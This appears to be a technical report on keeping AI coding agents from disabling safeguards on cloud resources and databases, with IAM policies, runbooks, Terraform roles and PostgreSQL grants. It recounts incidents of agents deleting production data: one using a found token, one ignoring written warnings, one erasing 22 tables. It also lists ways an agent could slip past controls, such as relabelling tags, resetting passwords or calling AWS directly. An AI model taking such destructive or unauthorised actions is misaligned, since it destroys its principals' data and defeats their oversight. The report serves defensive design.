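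Vendors' descriptions can omit this limit. The cloud security company Fugue states in *RDS instance ‘Deletion Protection’ should be enabled* that the setting ensures nobody can delete the database "accidentally or intentionally". It then shows how to turn the setting on with `modify-db-instance`. The same command turns it off, so the claim about intentional deletion is true only of people who lack permission to run that command.

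The company can't write a policy that refuses a request because it turns deletion protection off. The policy language can't check the new value, even though the request contains it and AWS's activity log records it. The company can still learn that someone turned the protection off by using an alert rule. The software company Elastic's rule, mentioned in the first section, and Rulehound's *AWS RDS Deletion Protection Disabled* both look for modifications with `deletionProtection` set to false.

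AWS provides narrow conditions for some other safeguards. A storage policy can set the minimum and maximum retention for S3 files, and AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes a similar approach for backup vaults across an organisation. AWS could add a condition key for deletion protection too, so the inventory should record the date someone last checked the reference.

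Until then, a company can put another service between the agent and RDS. AWS does this in AWS Managed Services, where it runs infrastructure for customers. AWS's *RDS Database Stack* describes a type of change request that only updates deletion protection, so a request to change the protection can be told apart from a request to resize. The company could also build a small service that holds `rds:ModifyDBInstance` and accepts only a new storage size from the agent.

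### An unclear case on Google Cloud

Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service, has a deletion protection setting that is off by default. The documentation is inconsistent about which permission controls it. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion*, only a user whose role includes `compute.instances.create` can turn the setting off. If so, any agent that creates virtual machines can also turn off their deletion protection.

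Google Cloud's *Change the deletion protection setting for an existing VM* describes a dedicated request for changing the setting. Turbot's *Control*, part of the documentation for a third-party compliance tool, lists a dedicated permission, `compute.instances.setDeletionProtection`. If Google checks that permission for the change, a company can easily keep the power to turn off this safeguard separate from the credential that acts on the VM.

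A company can settle the question by creating a test machine and two test identities, each with only one of the two permissions, and checking which identity can turn the protection off. Until then, it is safer to assume that an agent able to create machines can also turn it off. An agent with either of the ready-made roles Google recommends for the task, Compute Admin or Compute Instance Admin, can do so whichever document is correct.

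### Retention locks

S3 Object Lock is a retention lock for individual versions of a file, and it comes in two modes.

In governance mode, most users can't delete or overwrite the locked version. According to AWS, anyone with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can do both, and can also shorten the retention period or clear it. The request must include a header stating that the caller wants to bypass the lock. An agent with the permission can add this header without asking anyone, so it serves only as a confirmation. AWS says the web console includes the header by default, so an administrator with the permission may delete a locked file there without noticing that it was locked.

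In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version before the date, shorten the period, or change the mode. This includes the account's root user, who otherwise has full control. The only way to remove the data early is to delete the AWS account.

Neither mode guarantees that applications can still find the file. If an agent asks S3 to delete a locked file without naming a version, S3 reports success and adds a marker that hides the file. The locked version still exists and someone can recover it, but applications that request the current file will not find it, which can cause an outage.

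Object Lock also has an option for data whose expiry date nobody knows yet. The company places an *event hold* and chooses a duration, say 30 days. The file stays locked while the hold is on, and releasing the hold starts the 30 days. Lowering the duration doesn't bring an existing expiry date forward. The delay works much like soft delete, because if an agent released the hold by mistake, people would still have a month to notice.

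AWS Backup, which stores copies of databases, disks and other resources in vaults, offers the same two modes. A user with `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` can remove a governance lock at any time, according to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. A user with `backup:PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration`, the permission for creating a lock, can also change the terms of an existing governance lock, so both permissions belong with the removal credential.

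A compliance lock on a vault begins with a grace time of at least three days, during which someone can still remove it, but afterwards not even AWS can. The vault's description shows `"Locked": true` both during and after the grace time, so anyone filling in the inventory also needs to check the `LockDate` field, which gives the moment the lock becomes permanent.

The lock protects each backup only until it expires, and each backup keeps the lifetime set at its creation. A minimum retention period rejects new backups with shorter lifetimes but doesn't extend those already in the vault. A locked vault can therefore still end up empty as its backups expire. The lock also doesn't prevent someone from stopping new backups.

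The main danger of compliance mode is that nobody can undo a mistake. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a user describes accidentally placing a backup with unlimited retention in a locked vault meant to keep backups for six days. The answer was that neither the customer nor AWS could change it. AWS charges for storage in the meantime. Setting a maximum retention period before locking the vault would have made that backup job fail.

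An agent with permission to create locks could make the same mistake. In AWS Backup, including one optional parameter turns a governance lock into a compliance lock. According to Dell's *ECS*, a policy can't restrict which Object Lock mode a user sets as a bucket's default, because the mode is in the request body, where conditions don't apply. The inventory should therefore also include permissions to create permanent locks, even though these locks add protection.

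AWS expects most customers to use governance mode, since they have no legal duty to keep unalterable records. That is reasonable advice about regulation, but it doesn't address how confident a company can be that an agent will never obtain the bypass permission. Governance mode passes the test only if the agent can't obtain that permission, while compliance mode doesn't depend on it. For a company that could not survive losing its orders, one copy in compliance mode with a retention period of a few weeks seems worth the storage bill. Governance mode is enough for most other data. AWS suggests trying out the retention settings in governance mode first.

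### Indirect removals

The inventory should include the permissions that could make a safeguard stop working while it is still on, even though none of them contains the safeguard's name.

| Change | Effect | Permission to list |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten how long RDS keeps automated backups | Older recovery points disappear | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` |
| Delete a manual snapshot | A copy that would have survived deletion of the database is gone | `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot` |
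| Stop copying backups to another region | No new copies arrive there | `rds:StopDBInstanceAutomatedBackupsReplication` |
| Schedule deletion of an encryption key | Backups remain, but nobody will be able to read them | `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` |
| Edit a tag that a policy relies on | The policy stops covering the database | `rds:AddTagsToResource`, `rds:RemoveTagsFromResource` |
| Disable a machine image | Nobody can restore a server from it until someone enables it again | `ec2:DisableImage` |
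| Lock new files for a shorter time than the bucket's default | Protection on those files ends early | `s3:PutObjectRetention` |

Encryption keys are easy to overlook because they may belong to a different team. If someone deletes the key that encrypted a backup, the company can't use the backup, even if a vault lock protects it. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and the deletion can be canceled during that time. The description of a backup vault includes the identifier of its key, so whoever draws up the inventory can find each vault's key and check who may delete that key.

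Dividing RDS permissions by database depends on tags. Suppose the company forbids the agent to modify or delete anything with the tag `stage=production`. If the agent can edit tags, it can relabel the orders database as a test database and then modify or delete it. One of the sample policies in AWS's *Example policies* would allow this relabelling, because it permits a user to add or remove the `stage` tag as long as the value is `test`, `qa` or `production`. The example is meant only to keep labels consistent, and it would be a mistake to give that policy to an agent whose other permissions depend on the tag.

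S3's default retention has a similar weakness. A bucket can lock every new file for 30 days by default, but a setting on an individual file overrides it. An agent that can set retention could upload the next backup with a one-day lock. In this case, AWS offers a condition, `s3:object-lock-remaining-retention-days`, that lets the bucket's owner enforce a minimum lock period.

Closing the account removes even the compliance locks. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and, if nobody reopens it, deletes the contents of its backup vaults, including locked ones. Microsoft says an Azure lock doesn't stop anyone from cancelling a subscription, although Azure first deactivates the resources and deletes them only after a waiting period. Google's liens guard against this at the project level. The inventory for the orders database should therefore include whoever can close the account that holds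 it, even if that person has no RDS permissions.

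## Splitting the permissions in a cloud account

Once a company knows which permission turns off each safeguard, it can take those permissions away from its agent. On AWS, it first gives the agent its own identity. It then sets explicit denials that the agent's own policy can't override, and finds another way to do any routine work that the denials block. If a pipeline applies changes for the agent, the company needs to treat the pipeline's credentials the same way.

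### A separate identity for the agent

A coding agent on a developer's laptop uses whatever AWS credentials it finds there. AWS warns in a security blog post on agents' access that these are often for the developer's own administrator role, or even a production role. Such roles have broad permissions because they were meant for people, who would use some judgement. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, regardless of the task they intended it for.

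AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, one of the recommendations in the Agentic AI Lens, calls for a dedicated role for each type of agent. A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily. Its name should identify the owner, for example `agent-role-orders`, and it should carry the tag `PrincipalType: Agent`. If several agents share one role, or an agent shares a role with a person, the logs can't show who did what.

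The next step is to stop the agent from switching to a person's role. A credential holder switches roles by calling `sts:AssumeRole`, and each role has a trust policy listing who may assume it. AWS recommends refusing agents in the trust policies of the engineers' roles and also adding an organisation-wide policy that denies the call whenever the caller has the agent tag and the role belongs to a human operator.

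These rules don't help if the agent finds an engineer's key in a file and uses it directly, as the PocketOS agent did with a token, because AWS then treats the request as the engineer's. The removal credential therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't read, which usually means running the agent in a container or on another machine. Naming a narrow role in the agent's configuration file isn't enough if the agent can also read the developer's other credentials.

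AWS also offers a way to restrict an agent without giving it a separate role, but it works only for requests sent through AWS's Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Many agents call tools through MCP, and these servers pass agents' requests on to AWS services, marking each one with the condition key `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`. In a post introducing such keys, AWS shows a policy that lets a role read files and denies deletion whenever a request carries this mark. If another policy lets the role delete files, a developer and an agent could share the role, and the denial would stop only the agent. But an agent that can run shell commands can avoid the denial by calling AWS directly, because those requests aren't marked. AWS acknowledges this gap and relies on the role's own permissions to cover it.

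Companies that blocked these servers early on should check that their policies still work. According to AWS's troubleshooting guide, denials written with the older `aws-mcp` actions no longer have any effect.

### How AWS decides on a request

Several policies can apply to the same request, and they come from different places.

| Policy | What it applies to | Can it grant access? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | One role or user | Yes |
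| Resource policy | One resource, such as a storage bucket | Yes |
| Permissions boundary | One role or user | No, it sets a maximum |
| Session policy | One session of a role | No, it sets a maximum |
| Service control policy | Every identity in an account or group of accounts | No, it sets a maximum |
| Resource control policy | Every resource in an account or group of accounts | No, it sets a maximum |

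AWS (2025) describes the order in which it evaluates policies. It first checks all the policies for a statement that denies the request, and if it finds one, it refuses the request even if other policies allow it. Otherwise it checks that the resource control policies and the service control policies allow the request. It then looks for a grant in a resource policy or in the role's identity policy, and finally checks the permissions boundary and the session policy. If nothing grants the request, AWS refuses it. The exception is the account's root user, which has full access by default, so an agent should never have root credentials.

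For most requests, the agent can therefore do only what its own policy grants and every maximum also allows. A boundary that allows only reading and resizing databases limits the agent to those tasks, even if someone later gives its role full administrator access.

Leaving a permission out of a boundary is weaker than denying it. If a resource policy grants access directly to the agent's session, AWS allows the request even though the boundary doesn't include the permission. An explicit denial blocks the request even then. The company should explicitly deny the permissions on the removal list in a service control policy, or in the boundary if it has only one account. That way, a developer who widens the agent's own policy to get a task done can't accidentally undo the denial.

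Session policies suit companies that write their own agents, because the program around the model can request a session limited to what the next tool needs, such as read-only access. That program has to make the request itself and keep the model from using the full role. AWS applies no extra limit without a session policy, so an agent that starts its own sessions can avoid the limit by leaving the policy out.

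AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of advice the company sent to NIST, argues that security should rest on fixed controls outside the model. Instructions in a prompt can fail because someone may plant text that overrides them. AWS sells a product built on this principle, but the Replit case, where eleven written warnings failed, supports the same conclusion.

### A worked policy

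This is a plausible first policy for the agent that looks after the orders database and clears away old test databases.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ManageDatabases",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "rds:DescribeDBInstances",
        "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
        "rds:CreateDBSnapshot",
        "rds:DeleteDBInstance"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
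    }
  ]
}
```

It includes `rds:CreateDBSnapshot` because, according to AWS's reference, a deletion call can involve that action. Without that permission, the agent might be able to delete only by skipping the final snapshot.

Suppose the agent asks to increase the storage of `orders` to 200 GB. No policy denies the request, no boundary applies, and the organisation's policies allow everything by default. The statement above grants `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, so the request succeeds.

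The agent then asks to turn off deletion protection on `orders`. AWS checks the same role, action and database as before, finds the same grant, and allows the request. No condition key covers the protection setting, so the permission check can't distinguish this request from a resize.

When the agent asks to delete `orders`, the policy allows that too. After the permission check passes, RDS still refuses the request if deletion protection is on, but it deletes the database if the agent has just turned protection off.

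The company could deny `rds:ModifyDBInstance` on production databases, which produces the arrangement described at the start of this report, or it could deny `rds:DeleteDBInstance` instead.

| Request on `orders` | First policy | Modifying denied | Deleting denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase storage | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Turn off deletion protection | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete, with protection on | Refused by RDS | Refused by RDS | Refused by policy |
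| Delete, with protection off | Allowed | Allowed | Refused by policy |

The first two rows are the same in every column. If an engineer can handle the occasional resize, denying modification is enough, provided protection is already on. If the agent has to resize production databases regularly, the company needs one of three remedies.

### Denying deletion as well

The quickest remedy is to let the agent keep modifying production databases but deny it permission to delete them. The company can do this by attaching a service control policy to the account.

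```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "AgentsCannotDeleteProduction",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
        "rds:AddTagsToResource",
        "rds:RemoveTagsFromResource"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent",
          "aws:ResourceTag/stage": "production"
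        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The denial applies only when both conditions hold, so the agent can still delete test databases and engineers can still delete anything their own policies allow. The denial includes the two tagging actions because the agent could otherwise relabel `orders` as a test database. AWS's *Specifying conditions* recommends securing tags this way wherever access depends on them.

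This takes a few minutes to set up and little work afterwards, since companies rarely delete production databases. When they do, an engineer has to make the deletion. The denial can also interfere with upgrades. One way to upgrade an RDS database is a blue/green deployment, in which AWS builds a second copy that the company tests and then switches to. Removing the deployment can require `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, so an engineer may have to delete any copy that carries the production tag.

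The weakness is that `rds:ModifyDBInstance` also lets the agent leave deletion protection off, shorten the time that RDS keeps backups, and set a new main password for the database. If the agent can reach the database over the network, it can then log in with that password and drop the tables. Denying deletion therefore prevents the accident in the orders story, but it doesn't keep the data safe from the agent.

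### Routing routine changes through a playbook

The second remedy takes the modify permission away from the agent and gives it to a fixed procedure that can make only one change. The agent can start the procedure but can't alter what it does.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Microsoft, where more than 20 agents help run the network in hundreds of data centres. The agents can read from the core platform and network devices but can't write to them. When an agent decides that something needs fixing, it hands the job to one of more than 60 *playbooks*, which are fixed sequences of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. Each playbook has write access only for its own task.

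The system requires stricter authorisation for riskier operations. Reading requires only standing permission. Configuration changes require temporary access that lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can make them only through a playbook. Production writes in the top tier require several people to approve each operation, and agents can't start the approval process. The designers reason that an unpredictable actor should never be able to authorise its own high-risk work, however good its record.

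The system can also check the values in a request, which AWS's permissions for RDS can't do for deletion protection. A rule can let a role change a configuration but reject the request if the environment's name begins with "prod-". Malik and colleagues found that checks on values caused most of the refusals. They also report that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated abilities.

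Over eight months the system recorded no unauthorised writes. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all, and it wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The people who built the system reported these results, and they didn't compare it with agents working under simpler rules. An "unauthorised write" is presumably one that the rules forbid, so a permitted playbook that changed the wrong device wouldn't count. The figures are good evidence that such a system can run at scale without refusing much legitimate work, but weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

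Under this design, an agent may be unable to handle an incident at night, after everyone has logged off, because each agent works with permissions delegated by a person who must have an active session.

A company can build a small version of this separation with AWS Systems Manager Automation, which runs procedures called runbooks. In this example, the runbook changes only the storage of the orders database.

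```yaml
schemaVersion: "0.3"
assumeRole: "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/resize-orders"
parameters:
  StorageGB:
    type: Integer
mainSteps:
  - name: resize
    action: aws:executeAwsApi
    inputs:
      Service: rds
      Api: ModifyDBInstance
      DBInstanceIdentifier: orders
      AllocatedStorage: "{{ StorageGB }}"
```

The `assumeRole` line matters most. According to AWS's *Run an automated operation powered by Systems Manager Automation*, a runbook normally acts with the permissions of whoever started it. With a service role, it acts with that role's permissions, even if the person or agent who started it has no access to the database. If a company forgets this line, the runbook will fail, and the company may be tempted to fix it by giving the agent `rds:ModifyDBInstance` again.

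The `resize-orders` role has that permission, so it could also turn off deletion protection. Only the text of the runbook prevents this, so the agent must not be able to edit the runbook or use the role in any other way. In its best practices guide, AWS recommends a trust policy that lets only Systems Manager Automation in that account assume the role. The company should also allow the agent to start only this runbook. A caller can name a service role when starting a runbook, so the agent might otherwise pass `resize-orders` to one that makes a different change.

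Splitting the permissions mostly takes engineering time, because someone has to write, test and maintain a playbook for each routine change. Any change without a playbook has to wait for a person. AWS's advice on extending agents' autonomy can help a team choose what to automate. Under that advice, a company records what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened, and relaxes approval for one type of operation at a time when the record is good. A resize that engineers have approved thirty times without changing the agent's recommendation is a good candidate for a playbook.

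### Keeping copies in another account

The third remedy is to keep backups where the agent can't delete them, in case it deletes the live database. The company opens a second AWS account for these backups and gives the agent no role in it. The production account can send copies there but can't delete them. The encryption key for the copies should also belong to the second account, so that nobody in production can delete it.

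An anonymous commenter on Alexey Grigorev's write-up of his lost database suggests this arrangement, with a backup vault in a separate account where Terraform's role can't delete anything. The comment is anonymous, but the losses described earlier also support the idea. Grigorev's nightly export to S3 is out of Terraform's reach but still in the same account, so an agent with his full access could probably delete it too.

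This remedy also covers routes that nobody thought of, such as dropped tables or a new main password. But the shop still stays offline while someone restores the database, and if the copies are nightly, it can lose up to a day's orders. The company also has to pay for storage and practise restoring, or it won't know whether the copies work until an emergency.

| Remedy | What the agent can still do alone | Main cost |
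|---|---|---|
| Deny deletion as well | Turn off protection, shorten backup retention, reset the main password | An engineer handles deletions |
| Playbook | Resize the database | Writing and maintaining a playbook for each task |
| Copies in another account | Delete the live database | Storage, restoring, and orders since the last copy |

The remedies work well together. For most companies, denying deletion and keeping copies elsewhere seems the best place to start, because both are quick to set up and the copies can restore data if the denial fails to block a deletion. Playbooks become worthwhile when the agent makes the same few changes every week.

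### When the agent only edits files

Many agents have no AWS permissions of their own. They edit Terraform files, and when the files change, an automated process called a *pipeline* applies them with its own credential. Terraform compares the files with its record of what exists. It creates whatever is in the files but missing from the record, changes whatever differs, and destroys whatever is in the record but no longer in the files.

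An agent can therefore delete a database by deleting some text. If the pipeline applies every change automatically, the agent can do everything the pipeline's credential can do, so the company hasn't separated the permissions. If a person has to approve each change first, that person becomes the second holder, even if they don't think of themselves as holding a credential.

The reviewer needs to read both the edited lines and Terraform's *plan*, which lists what Terraform is about to create, change and destroy. Terraform can't make some changes to an existing resource, so it destroys the resource and creates a new one. For instance, RDS can encrypt a database's storage only when it creates the database. Adding a line that turns on encryption would therefore make Terraform replace the orders database with an empty one. The reviewer can see this in the plan, but in the file the new line looks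 like a security improvement.

A reviewer can still approve a mistake, as Grigorev did. When a reader asked whether a check before deletion would have helped, he said the loss would most likely still have happened.

### Separate roles for planning and applying

Terraform only has to read the account to make a plan, so the pipeline can use one role for planning and a stronger one for applying. The consultancy Cloud Posse used to have a single Terraform role per account, so it couldn't let people run a plan, even to check their syntax, without also letting them apply changes.

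The split matters more with agents, because planning can do harm. A Terraform file can call an outside program, which runs while Terraform is making the plan, before any review. If the planning step has the stronger role, an agent's unreviewed edit can use that role.

HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider* explains how to set this up in HCP Terraform, its hosted Terraform service. Each run gets a short-lived token that names the organisation, project, workspace and phase, which is either `plan` or `apply`. The apply role's trust policy accepts only tokens whose phase is `apply`, and the plan role's accepts only `plan`. HashiCorp also gives an example for people who want one role for both phases, with an asterisk in place of the phase. One easy mistake is to copy that example onto the apply role, which lets the planning step use it. Another is to set a general role but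 forget the specific one for planning, in which case the service uses the general role without warning.

The finished sequence has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a change to the files.
2. The pipeline makes a plan with the read-only role.
3. An engineer reads the plan and approves it.
4. The pipeline applies that same plan with the stronger role.

The agent must not be able to approve its own change, start the last step, or edit the pipeline's configuration without review. Read-only access to Terraform's state file also needs care, because the file can contain the database password.

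### What Terraform's own settings protect

A Terraform file for the orders database might contain two safeguards.

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier          = "orders"
  allocated_storage   = 100
  deletion_protection = true

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
    ignore_changes  = [allocated_storage]
  }
}
```

The `deletion_protection` line controls the setting in RDS. `prevent_destroy` exists only in Terraform, which rejects any plan that would destroy the resource, including a plan to replace it or a `terraform destroy`. Grigorev added both after his loss.

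However, `prevent_destroy` works only while it is in the file. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that Terraform doesn't save this setting in its record. If someone removes the whole block describing the database, the setting goes too, and Terraform plans to destroy the database as it would any resource missing from the files. HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* warns that commenting out the block has the same effect.

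| Edit to the file | What happens when the pipeline applies it |
|---|---|
| Set `deletion_protection` to `false` | Terraform turns the protection off in RDS |
| Remove only the `lifecycle` block | The database is unaffected, but later plans can destroy it |
| Remove the whole block | Terraform tries to delete the database, and RDS refuses because protection is on |
| Turn protection off in one change, remove the whole block in the next | Terraform deletes the database |

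RDS deletion protection is the stronger of the two because it stays on even if the file that set it is lost. An agent would have to apply two changes to get past it, which would give a reviewer two chances to notice. Someone who wants Terraform to stop managing the database without deleting it can use a removal instruction that sets `destroy = false`.

Terraform can also restore a safeguard. If an agent turns off deletion protection directly in AWS, the next plan shows that the setting differs from the file, and applying the plan turns protection back on. A nightly plan would therefore detect this change, which a policy that denies only deletion would still allow.

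The `ignore_changes` line lets the resize playbook and Terraform work on the same database. Without it, Terraform would try to return the storage to 100 GB after each resize. The line should list only the storage setting. HashiCorp also allows the value `all`, but then Terraform would no longer detect that deletion protection was off.

### What is proportionate

Grigorev told Rootly that if he had a team for each service, he would "absolutely" have separate accounts for development and production, so that an agent working in one couldn't reach the other. But he works alone and didn't want the extra administration or expense. He also considered Atlantis, a tool that applies Terraform changes only through a reviewed pipeline, but decided that approving his own changes would be overkill. He accepts the remaining risk because he now has backups he trusts.

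He is right that two full environments are a lot of work for one person. But reviewing his own pipeline would add more than he thinks, because the agent would propose each change and he would approve it, so there are two parties even though only one is human. The review wouldn't have saved his database in February, when he approved of the deletion, but it would stop an agent that acted without asking.

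A solo developer can get most of the benefit in an afternoon. They can give the agent its own role, with a permissions boundary that denies deletion in production, and run the agent somewhere that doesn't hold their own keys. They can also turn on deletion protection and keep backups in a second account used for nothing else. This avoids most of the overhead Grigorev wanted to escape, because nobody has to deploy or maintain software in that account. The developer can add playbooks and organisation-wide policies later.

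A large team should separate development and production accounts, set the denials across the whole organisation, and use different roles for planning and applying. Such a team will find it difficult to keep hundreds of rules up to date. At Microsoft, a central team controlled the access rules for the first three months. The teams that owned each tool then took over and kept their rules in files that colleagues had to review. Malik and colleagues report that the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. The platform still enforced some limits that no team could override, to keep security consistent. Malik and colleagues list as a limitation that the approach assumes each team knows enough about security to write correct rules.

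## Splitting the permissions inside a database

Deletion protection doesn't stop an agent that can log in to the orders database from dropping its tables. The command `DROP TABLE orders` goes to the database software, not AWS's management interface, so AWS's policies don't apply to it either. Databases have their own accounts and permissions, and the company has to split those as well.

### Three roles in PostgreSQL

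Suppose the orders database runs on PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL accounts are called *roles*, and every table has one role as its owner. An administrator could set up three roles like this, adding passwords separately.

```sql
CREATE ROLE orders_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE orders_migrator LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE orders_agent LOGIN;

GRANT orders_owner TO orders_migrator WITH INHERIT FALSE, SET TRUE;

ALTER SCHEMA shop OWNER TO orders_owner;
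ALTER TABLE shop.orders OWNER TO orders_owner;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO orders_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON shop.orders TO orders_agent;
```

`orders_owner` owns the table and the schema (the named group of tables that contains it), but nobody can log in as that role. `orders_migrator` can log in and temporarily become the owner with the command `SET ROLE orders_owner`. The agent logs in as `orders_agent`, which can read, add and change orders.

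| Command on `shop.orders` | What it requires | `orders_agent` | `orders_migrator` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the table | Owning the table or its schema, or being a superuser | Refused | Allowed after `SET ROLE` |
| Add or remove a column | Owning the table, or being a superuser | Refused | Allowed after `SET ROLE` |
| Truncate the table | `TRUNCATE` privilege | Refused | Allowed after `SET ROLE` |
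| Delete every row | `DELETE` privilege | Refused | Allowed after `SET ROLE` |
| Change every row | `UPDATE` privilege | Allowed | Allowed after `SET ROLE` |

The rule for dropping a table comes from PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE*. Truncating a table empties it at once but keeps the table itself. The result is the same as deleting every row, but PostgreSQL has separate privileges for truncating and deleting. In *Why does TRUNCATE require a special privilege?*, Fernandes (2026) asked the project's mailing list for the reason, and one person replied that truncating doesn't set off the triggers that run on deletion. A company that relies on such a trigger to archive deleted orders would have no archive of the truncated orders. The common shortcut `GRANT ALL` includes both privileges.

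According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual, the right to drop a table comes with owning it, and nobody can grant or revoke that right separately. Owners can revoke their own `DELETE` privilege to guard against accidental deletions, but they can always grant it back. If the agent owns the table, the credential it acts with can therefore remove this safeguard.

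A table normally belongs to the role that created it, so an agent that creates tables can also drop them. In the setup above, the migrator runs `SET ROLE` before creating tables, and Crunchy Data's *Role Membership* explains that the new tables then belong to the owner role.

The split is easy to undo by accident. If an agent lacks permission to add a column, someone may fix the error by making the agent a member of `orders_owner`. Members can do whatever the owner can, including dropping the table. The manual used to list only the owner as having this right, until Laurenz Albe proposed a correction in *Role membership and DROP* (2019). Adding `INHERIT FALSE` to the membership doesn't help, because the agent can still run `SET ROLE` to act as the owner.

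Functions can also give the agent permissions that its own role lacks. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function by default, and a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's permissions. If `orders_owner` has such a function for clearing out old orders, the agent can probably call it. Cloud permissions still matter too, since an agent with `rds:ModifyDBInstance` can reset the main password and log in as the administrator.

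### Oracle and SQL Server

A PostgreSQL superuser can ignore all of these rules. Oracle sells a database option called Database Vault that restricts administrators too. It protects *realms*, which are groups of objects such as all the tables in a schema. Oracle explains that the owner of a table in a traditional realm can still read and change its rows but needs extra authorisation to alter its structure. In a mandatory realm, even the owner needs authorisation to read the rows.

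Database Vault can also restrict individual commands. Oracle's *Configuring Command Rules* lists `DROP TABLE`, `TRUNCATE TABLE`, `DELETE` and `UPDATE` among the statements a rule can cover, and a rule can include conditions, such as allowing structural changes only outside business hours. These rules override the owner's privileges, so an agent could own a table and still be unable to drop it, which isn't possible with PostgreSQL's permissions. But a Database Vault rule on `DROP TABLE` would not stop the agent from removing a column, because that is an `ALTER TABLE` command.

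The people who set these rules are supposed to be separate from those who run the database. A security administrator with the role `DV_OWNER` manages the rules, and an account manager with `DV_ACCTMGR` creates users. Neither role includes access to the company's data. `SYS`, the built-in account with the widest powers, can't grant these roles while Database Vault is on. Oracle warns that this protection ends if someone disables Database Vault, so the list of safeguards should record who can do that.

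Companies often relax this separation. Oracle (2024) says in its data sheet that organisations with few administrators can give several of these responsibilities to one person. Oracle A-Team, a group of the company's engineers, calls perfect separation from the start unrealistic and notes that customers may grant the roles back to `SYS`. In Oracle's own tutorial, the user who creates the realm can also create and drop tables in the schema it protects. This doesn't weaken the protection against an agent if the agent's account has none of these powers. Database Vault also has a simulation mode, which records violations without blocking them, so a company can find out which of the agent's ordinary tasks a new rule would block.

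SQL Server, Microsoft's database, has no equivalent separation at the top level. Members of its `sysadmin` role can do anything on the server, and Microsoft says that nobody can deny them a permission. A removal credential that had only the `securityadmin` role, which manages logins, could still grant most server permissions, and Microsoft's *Server-level roles* advises treating that role as equivalent to `sysadmin`. An agent should have neither role. Below that level, SQL Server can support much the same arrangement as PostgreSQL. SQLServerCentral's *Why Developers Shouldn’t Have sysadmin access in SQL Server* recommends giving developers rights to particular schemas and having a pipeline's service account make structural changes in production.

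### Why agents have strong roles

An agent that only answered questions about orders would only need to read them. But people mostly use coding agents to build and change applications, and a new feature often needs a new table or column. Developers make these changes with *schema migrations*, files of commands that alter a database's structure. In PostgreSQL, altering a table requires owning it, so the easiest way to let an agent run migrations is to give it the owner's login.

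The agent often has that login from the start because it created the database. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that agents create about 60% of new databases on Supabase, a hosting platform built on PostgreSQL. The company wants agents to be able to work without human intervention.

Migration tools add to the danger because several of their commands erase data as part of their normal operation. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes three such commands in Prisma, a database toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript whose development Madden leads.

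- `prisma migrate reset` empties the database so that a developer can start again. Earlier releases recommended this command as the way out when they couldn't deal with the condition of a database.
- `prisma db push` makes the database match the description in the code, and deletes data that no longer fits.
- Commands that use a *shadow database* erase it without asking. This is a disposable database in which Prisma replays all past migrations to work out what the real one should look like.

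Prisma warns before some of these operations, but when a warning stops an automated run, the error message includes the option that skips it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. Madden mentions a case in which a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because the settings file pointed to production. In *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, Tianzhou (2026) says the Replit agent also destroyed Lemkin's data with a push command.

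Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects an agent, it has refused to run its most destructive commands until a person consents. Version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. These changes should prevent many accidents, but Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database login from connecting directly and running arbitrary commands.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

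In late July 2026 a developer trying out Claude Code lost the contents of a live database through the shadow database option. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes a Reddit post in which the developer says that Claude Code wiped everything "within 10 mins" and that weaker models had worked on the same project without doing so.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account based on the developer's posts. The developer was reworking a personal website with comparison pages and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database on Supabase, letting it run commands and fix schema problems by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema, and gave the production database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma erased the production database and began rebuilding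 the tables from an outdated folder of migrations.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, almost 130 entries about tools, and 21 comparison configurations. The reset did not recreate two of the tables, even as empty ones, because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent then stopped, told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from partial backups and other sources.

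The agent used the access it had been given and did not have to switch off a safeguard or look for another credential. The command it ran, `migrate diff`, sounds as if it only compares things, and a person who saw it in a permission prompt might well have approved it.

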